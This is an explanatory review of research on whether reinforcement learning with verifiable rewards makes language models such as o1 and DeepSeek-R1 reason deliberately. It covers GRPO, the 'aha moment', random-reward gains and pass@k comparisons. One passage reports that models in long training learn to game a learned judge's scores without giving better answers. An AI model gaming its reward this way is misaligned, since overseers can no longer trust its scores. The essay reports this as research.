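# Does reinforcement learning make language models reason deliberately? The evidence, and the limits of the System 1 and System 2 analogy

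## The question, the training method and the two kinds of thinking

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The best-known early example is o1, which the American company OpenAI announced in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. Both companies relied on reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that most modern language models write before answering.

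Researchers often say that this training makes models think deliberately. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), a paper about a refinement of the method, says in passing that the training "encourages models to perform more deliberative reasoning". Others borrow terms from psychology and describe a move from fast "System 1" to slow "System 2" thinking. Test scores did rise, often steeply, but scores alone cannot settle whether these researchers are right, because a model might write more and score better without doing what a careful person does with a hard problem. Judging the claim requires knowing how a model produces text, what the training rewards, and what psychologists meant by the two systems.

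### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how this works in the transformer, the network design behind essentially all large language models. The network passes all the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. Because of the randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

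A model has the same number of layers for every question. It can do many operations in parallel within each layer, but the number of layers limits how many dependent operations it can do in sequence in one pass. Suppose the task is to follow five cards through two hundred swaps. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the work is hard to do in parallel. If the model writes down the order of the cards after every swap, each new line needs only one swap's worth of work, because the previous line records the result so far. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares the written token to "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a memory that the network updates as it goes.

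Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer's depth limits the number of serial steps it can perform without intermediate tokens, and that writing T such tokens raises the limit to T. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can compute anything a circuit of T simple logic gates can, if it may write T tokens first. Without those tokens, or with a number that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the same kind of transformer is limited to AC⁰, a class of shallow circuits that cannot even take a majority vote over their inputs. For transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input, the theoretical advantage of long written working rests partly on conjecture, since Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the relevant question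 about circuit classes as open in August 2026.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four synthetic tasks. Modular addition splits easily into parallel parts, but the other three (composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit) probably do not. On those three, models without written steps needed a very deep network or failed, while models with written steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

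All this concerns what a network could do with the right weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. It doesn't show that a particular commercial model uses its written steps in this way. Earlier work that Li and colleagues cite had already given a reason for caution, because it found that asking a model for intermediate steps improved its answers even when the worked examples in the request contained wrong reasoning. So the extra text makes deliberate work possible, but a model may not use it for that.

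### Base models, prompted models and reasoning models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a mathematics question, it may answer or write more questions, because web pages often list many questions together.

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. Two common methods are to add "Let's think step by step" to the question and to put a few worked solutions before it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits both with substantial gains on complex tasks. Since prompting involves no training, whatever ability the model shows to write useful steps was already in the base model.

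Developers change a reasoning model's weights so that it produces long working without any special request. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step trick. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) goes further, saying that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails.

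Some reasoning models have not been through reinforcement learning themselves. DeepSeek, for example, also trained several smaller models to imitate outputs of its large one, a procedure called distillation. Reasoning models are also often compared with models that are not base models. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, a finished chat product that had a good deal of additional training.

### How the training works

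The usual method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Before that, developers mostly trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer, and used its predictions as scores. RLVR replaces that network with a program that checks the answer. This works where answers can be checked, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles.

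The steps are as follows, with the figures that *DeepSeek-R1* gives for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

1. Take a batch of questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used 32 at a time.
2. Have the current model write several complete outputs for each question, working and answer together. DeepSeek drew 16 per question and allowed each to run to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536.
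3. Run the checker on every output. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one; for a programming problem it runs the code against a set of tests.
4. Adjust the weights so that outputs with better scores become more probable and the others less so.
5. Repeat with the adjusted model. DeepSeek did this 10,400 times.

DeepSeek chose a program over a learned judge to score answers because it had observed that models in long training find ways to raise the judge's scores without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

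For step 4 DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each output with the others for the same question. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model writes 8 answers to a question and 2 are right, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two right answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones, with each right answer weighted three times as heavily as each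 wrong one. The algorithm keeps the change small by limiting how much credit a single update can get for shifting an answer's probability, and by penalizing the model when it moves far from a reference copy.

More generally, if a share p of the answers is right, a right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight this gives:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
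|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A lone success among failures gets the strongest push. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. (The exact values also depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 in the standard deviation turns +1.73 and −0.58 into +1.62 and −0.54.)

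The top and bottom rows are more important. When every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can only strengthen something the current model already produces occasionally. This limit is the starting point for the dispute over whether RLVR creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, which researchers try to settle by comparing models over many attempts. The table can't settle it, because what a model learns from one question can carry over to another. A problem that yields eight failures today may yield a success after thousands more updates.

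The reward depends on the final answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* explicitly places no constraint on the reasoning itself. In the version of GRPO that rewards outcomes, every token of an output receives the same advantage. If an output has a mistake in its third line, a correction in its ninth and the right answer at the end, every token gets +1.73, including those in the mistake. If another output has eleven sound lines and a mistake in the last, every token gets −0.58. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the reasoning version of the very old problem of working out which of many actions earned a delayed reward. Over thousands of samples, ways of working that tend to precede right answers should become more common. But a phrase that merely appears alongside right answers can become more common too, because the score doesn't distinguish it from a real check.

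Training can also grade the steps themselves. *DeepSeekMath* tried a learned model that scored each step, and *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes growing interest in such supervision, because rewards for outcomes alone make it hard to constrain the steps in between. DeepSeek did not grade steps when it trained R1-Zero and R1 on reasoning tasks. It added two other rewards, neither of which measures whether the working is sound. R1-Zero received one for placing its working between two markers, and the released DeepSeek-R1 received a further one for keeping its working in a single language.

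*OR Else* mentions a corrected variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, whose developers found that the original has a bias that can favour longer responses. This matters because people often take longer working as a sign of deeper thought. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each output, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives, and this alone can make a model drift towards longer responses.

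### Fast and slow thinking in people

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) describes them using the labels System 1 and System 2, which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed in 2000. System 1 processes are quick, spontaneous and nearly effortless, as when a student recognises the mathematics teacher walking into the classroom. System 2 processes are slower and take effort, concentration and the application of learned rules. Frederick's example is finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. Getting the answer, 138.43, requires knowing a procedure and being willing to carry it out.

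The interesting problems are those on which the two kinds of thinking give different answers. Suppose someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Frederick had good evidence that the wrong answer comes first even to people who get the problem right. In the margins of the answer sheets he found 10 cents crossed out beside 5 cents, and never the reverse. He combined the problem with two similar ones into the Cognitive Reflection Test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third got none of the problems right, and 17 percent got all three. On this account, the people who answered 5 cents had used System 2 to correct an error made by System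 1.

The terms System 1 and System 2 appealed to people who work on language models. OpenAI's announcement did not use them, but it compared o1's chain of thought to a person thinking for a long time before answering a difficult question. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a survey of the field around the terms. It classes ordinary models such as GPT-4o with System 1, as fast and heuristic, and describes o1, its successor o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as designed to emulate System 2. Part of its evidence is the wording of the chains of thought, which includes "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively".

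The comparison with System 2 combines two claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that reasoning models take longer and write more before answering. The second is that this writing serves the same function as reflection in a person. The appearance of the word "Wait" in a model's output is weak evidence for the second claim, because the training method rewards whatever accompanies right answers. Psychologists also disagree about how separate the two systems are, so the theory is a less settled standard for comparison than its popularity suggests.

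### What would count as deliberate reasoning

A definition that does not depend on psychology is more useful for interpreting experiments. Here, deliberate reasoning means working through steps that bear on the answer, checking them, matching effort to difficulty, and trying another approach when a step fails. This is close to what OpenAI claimed for o1, and it leaves aside whether a model is conscious or resembles a human. A long answer is not enough to meet this definition. Bista also judges reasoning by whether the intermediate steps help the model reach a result that passes a check, rather than by length.

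If training does produce deliberate reasoning in this sense, the trained model should be able to solve problems that the base model could not. A rise in average accuracy is not enough to show this, because accuracy also rises when a model more consistently gives a correct answer that it used to give one time in eight.

The steps should also affect the answer. If a researcher alters a line of the working and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't use that line, or at least had another way to reach the result. Effort should follow difficulty, with a long computation for a hard problem and a short one for 2 + 3. The model should also catch its errors and correct them, as people did when they crossed out 10 cents in Frederick's margins and gave the right answer. A model doesn't meet that human standard if it writes that it is checking its work and then repeats the mistake.

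A model can show some of these marks without the others. It might catch arithmetic mistakes and still use thousands of tokens on trivial sums, so the answer to the overall question may well differ for each mark.

The definition of deliberate reasoning neither includes nor implies fewer hallucinations (false or unsupported statements given as fact) or steadier answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. A model could check every line of a calculation and still invent the title of a book, because checking its own working cannot supply a fact it never learned. People commonly expect both benefits, which is natural because a person who checks their work makes fewer careless assertions and is harder to throw off with a change of phrasing.

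Finally, comparisons in this field tend to mix the effects of training, of writing more text before answering, and of the many other differences between one company's models and another's. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent. The two models differ both in training and in how much they write, so these figures do not show how much of the gap is due to each. The same o1 reached 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a separate scoring function picked from 1,000. The 19-point gain from 74 to 93 percent came entirely from more computation at the time of answering, without any change to the model.

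Isolating the effect of the training requires comparing the same base model before and after it, with equal limits on text length and number of attempts. To measure the effect of writing more text, researchers need to vary how much a single trained model writes. Comparisons between vendors are the weakest evidence for either effect, because the models differ in size, data, later training and built-in product instructions, and the companies rarely publish enough to correct for these differences.

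## How a model's written reasoning changes during reinforcement learning

Researchers who log a model's outputs during training can see when a way of writing appears, how common it becomes, and whether a different starting model develops it under the same training. Logs are much weaker evidence about the effect of that writing, because they record the score the model got but not the score it would have got without a sentence such as "let me check that".

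### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

The best-known record of this kind comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, the model soon solved over 90 percent of the easier problems, and its accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55 to about 90 percent.

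Unlike the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, this one follows a single model through its training, so differences between companies and products don't affect the result. But the responses grew steadily longer throughout the run, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing more.

The wording changed too. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words that three experts had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "check". By the end the model wrote them five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The paper calls this an "aha moment", and illustrates it with an answer from partway through training. For a > 1, the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of

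√(a − √(a + x)) = x

DeepSeek's model squared both sides of the equation twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", went back to the original equation, and started again by squaring both sides. The published excerpt stops there and contains no mistake or correction, although it is the most famous example of a model correcting itself. The fourth-degree equation was correct. It factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and the first factor leads to the answer.

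The word counts also need care, because longer answers contain more of every word. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, and incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206, both roughly eightfold increases. If answers grew by a similar factor in DeepSeek's own data, a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words would mean that those words became no more frequent relative to answer length.

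The model's use of "wait" surged at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, at step 8,200. DeepSeek reports that this change made both accuracy and answer length jump, so the surge may be due more to the new limit than to a sudden discovery by the model.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, kept the description of a model that "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", but also concluded that the base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. The supplement to the preprint attributes this to the base model's training text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, including what DeepSeek describes as a significant volume of reasoning traces, and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was given no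 demonstrations of reflection during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already been trained on many examples.

### What base models write before the training

Liu and colleagues gave the 500 MATH questions to six base models and looked for self-reflection in the answers, using both a short list of phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", and another language model that read each answer. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false alarms. Even "check again" could mislead, as in an answer that only tried one value of k after another and checked each.

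Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote some self-reflection. When answering a question about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base broke off a calculation with the words "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave the right formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so the training strengthened a behavior that was already there, as expected from how GRPO works.

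R1-Zero still correctly answered most of the questions that its base model had got wrong. But the finding undermines the claim that reflection first appears partway through training and then causes the gains.

### Why the answers get longer

Liu and colleagues suggested that R1-Zero's answers grew longer partly because of GRPO's length bias, which softens the penalty for long wrong answers. Among right answers, the same bias favours short ones, because each token gets a larger share of the reward. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore tends to shorten responses when it trains only on right answers and lengthen them when it trains only on wrong ones.

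To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, their corrected variant, which removes the division by answer length and by the standard deviation. Responses grew longer in both runs while rewards were rising, but after rewards levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers, with about the same accuracy. The task therefore rewards some of the added length, but some of it is padding in wrong answers.

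It is unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero. DeepSeek's earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath*, divides by length in its formula, but the latest version of *DeepSeek-R1* does not. R1-Zero's correct answers also lengthened about as much as its incorrect ones, although the bias favours shorter correct answers. The same weights produce both, so habits learned on incorrect answers could have spread to correct ones. But the bias does not easily explain an eightfold growth in the length of correct answers, so longer working probably did help the model earn rewards. The length curve would look the same whether it helped through careful checks, extra attempts, or simply more serial computation.

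### Two models, one game

If the base model supplies the habits that training strengthens, models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs search and planning but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

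Researchers trained two base models of about three billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from the American company Meta, for 250 steps with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for Llama.

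The researchers then had a language model label four behaviours in the outputs:

- Verification is checking an intermediate result, as in "Let's verify this result by...".
- Backtracking is explicitly giving up an approach that has failed and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is working from the target towards the given numbers, for example by noting that a target of 75 calls for a number that divides it.

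Qwen showed more of all four behaviors than Llama did before any reinforcement learning, and it improved as its verification and backtracking increased. Llama-3.1-70B still backtracked little, despite having more than twenty times as many weights.

This is only a correlation, since the two models differ in many other ways. The study's stronger evidence comes from changing the starting model. Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, then briefly trained the base models on them before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. One set of solutions had all four behaviours, one had only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one of the others. After priming on these solutions, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen. When the solutions had all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then strengthened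 backtracking and verification and weakened the other two, which is some evidence that it selects for behaviours that help in Countdown.

Two controls tested whether extra text was enough. One used an empty chain of thought, and the other used meaningless placeholder tokens, matched in length to the solutions with all four behaviours. Llama reached only about 30 to 35 percent after priming with either one, no better than without priming. Priming with an empty chain of thought made Qwen worse, because the model stopped producing the behaviours it had started with.

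Surprisingly, Llama did as well after priming only on solutions that displayed the four behaviours but reached a wrong answer as it did after priming on correct solutions. The examples evidently helped by giving the model a way of searching rather than by teaching it right answers. The later training, which still rewarded only correct answers, could then shape that way of searching.

Claude's solutions differ from filler in more than the four behaviours, since they also contain competent arithmetic about Countdown. A further experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the behaviours, and had another model rewrite both groups in the same question, thought and answer format. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. Llama trained on the set with the behaviours went on to match Qwen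 at Countdown, while Llama trained on the other set improved little. The two sets came from different documents and may differ in other ways, but neither was about Countdown.

This is good evidence that the behaviours help a model learn, at least for two small models and one game. It is less direct evidence that each written check in a finished answer has an effect. One reason to separate these claims is that Qwen stopped writing out its checks as training progressed. Early on, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of checking phrases at that stage would have shown verification declining, even though the model was still searching successfully.

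Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on earlier training when they tested the same Llama model on mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average on five tests from 3.3 to only 6.8 percent. After further pretraining on mathematical text, the same procedure raised it from 6.0 to 14.8 percent. After they added pretraining on questions joined to their solutions, the model started lower than either of the others, at 0.14 percent, but reached 20.7 percent, so a model's starting score is evidently a poor predictor of its score after reinforcement learning.

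### Gains from random rewards

For some models, a rise in accuracy during training doesn't prove that the model learned from its rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question test drawn from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.6 points, according to the figures that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote from the paper.

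Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should push each token's probability up about as often as down. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have an upper limit of 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so GRPO never clips an upward push. It does clip downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. Over many random updates, the probabilities of tokens that were already likely drift upwards.

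One of this model's common habits was writing solutions as Python code without running it. Under random rewards, the share of answers written this way rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Qwen's mathematical models are more accurate when they do this, so the model's score improved. The same rewards often did not improve the scores of Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

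Other researchers accept the result but dispute the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains in Qwen and none in Llama. It attributed the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen's training text had included the test questions. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that false rewards cause the model to switch to memorised answers.

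By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that it argues did not overlap with Qwen's, and concluded that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which fits contamination better than a general improvement in reasoning.

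But contamination can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens, either alone or preceded by a normal instruction to solve a maths problem. The two runs ended with sharply different accuracy, and the paper found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models. It attributes the difference to the instruction, which can bring out useful behaviour on its own that random updates then sometimes reinforce.

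A poor baseline prompt can also inflate such gains. Chandak and colleagues argue that any method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6 percent of MATH-500 with its standard template and 69.0 percent when given only the question. That 18.4-point gain is not far short of what random rewards achieved. With the template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the same model scored almost zero, so part of a training run that starts from there goes to recovering performance lost to the template.

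Correct rewards still did better than random ones on Qwen, and were the only kind that worked reliably on clean questions. Many early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5 models, so a rising curve in those attempts is weak evidence of new reasoning unless the researchers also ran the training with random rewards and tried other prompts.

### Whether changes of mind go with right answers

Liu and colleagues judged reflection more directly by comparing R1-Zero's answers that contained it with those that didn't. They chose questions on which the model sometimes reflected and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

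d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed the matter through training. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model with GRPO and, every 50 steps, collected eight answers to each question in a fixed test set, at four levels of randomness. This produced over a million answers. GPT-4o marked those in which the model dropped one approach for another partway through, and its labels agreed well with human ones.

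| Model and task | Answers with a change of approach | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |

The researchers also report pooled accuracy for the smallest model, which was 2.6 percent when the model changed its approach and 16.4 percent when it did not. These figures are best ignored because most of the changes occurred in a third task, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way.

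In mathematics, all three models are much less accurate when they change approach, but this is partly because they do so more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same problem, the smallest model's deficit shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. In crosswords, the apparent benefit of changing approach was no longer distinguishable from chance. They found no stage of training at which changing approach began to help, although telling the model to reconsider in a second attempt did raise its accuracy in mathematics.

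They conclude that these changes are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a mechanism of self-correction. The data are better evidence for instability than against self-correction. Even on a single problem, some attempts start badly, and a model has more reason to change course in those. Similarly, people who cross out their working probably get fewer answers right than people who never need to, but the crossing-out is unlikely to be the cause. Testing whether a change of course helps would require comparing a faltering attempt with the same attempt continued unchanged, and sorting finished answers by whether they contain a change does not provide that comparison.

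These were also short runs on small models. Training raised the three models' accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 8 points, far less than R1-Zero's 62 points on the AIME. The paper does include DeepSeek-R1, but gives two incompatible rates for how often it changes approach, at most 0.25 percent in one place and about 5 percent in another. The method also misses any change of plan that the model doesn't state explicitly, such as those in Qwen's trial and error at Countdown.

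Reflection may also help a model more during training than when it answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes research in which reflection in finished answers mostly confirmed what the model had already written and rarely changed the result. Yet models trained on text that contained more reflection were more often right at their first attempt. If that holds generally, examples of checking and backtracking help a model learn to solve problems, and much of the checking it later writes out is left over from training.

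## Comparing models before and after training over many attempts

Training can raise a model's accuracy just by making it more consistent, so researchers test for new abilities by giving both the base model and the trained model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves the same problems, the training has mainly made an existing ability more reliable.

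### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so researchers draw n samples (at least k of them), count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

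Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 1 correct answer in 4 samples, 3 of the 6 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50 percent. Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula would give 44 percent. That shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased. Researchers average the estimator's results over all the problems in a test.

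Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 2 percent of the time. After training, the model solves one of them 60 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1, the ordinary accuracy score, has risen from 2 to 30 percent, but its pass@256 has fallen from about 99 to 50 percent, which accuracy alone would not show. The base model scores higher when both models get 35 or more attempts at each problem.

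### The curves that cross

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They made the same comparison for programming and for mathematics problems with images, using starting models that had already had some instruction training. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same limit of 16,384 tokens. The researchers typically drew 128 to 1,024 samples per problem.

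The trained models did much better than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

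Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested on 821 others and on MATH-500. The GRPO run went as follows:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
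| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which says that base models outperform trained ones at large k on every benchmark. In the comparison of algorithms, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three were slightly ahead on the Omni-MATH test. The loss became clear only as training continued. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so some of the loss may come from repetition.

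Trained models may benefit less from extra attempts partly because their answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Over many attempts, the trained model then did slightly better than before, but still worse than the base model.

They also compared RLVR with distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve. It also fits the idea that a model learns new ways of solving problems more easily from a stronger teacher than from its own attempts.

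Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower when the model assigns the text's tokens higher probability. The solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own most typical outputs. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths. But they tested only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, which is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning paths.

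### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by accident. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns of this for tasks with few possible answers. The AIME is one such task, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing within that range would produce at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts on about 64 percent of the problems.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was getting correct answers by guessing. They removed the AIME problems that it could occasionally get right without showing its working, and the curves for the remaining 18 of 30 looked much the same. They also read the solutions to problems that each model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the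 filtered AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

Correct reasoning is less clearly defined than these counts suggest. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's solutions as a correct example. The problem describes a town of 900 residents and asks how many own all four items on a list. The model first reaches a negative number, writes that there must be an error, tries twice more and gets the correct answer, 73. Along the way, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other. The final method is sound, so the answer is hardly a guess, but a strict marker would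 reject the working.

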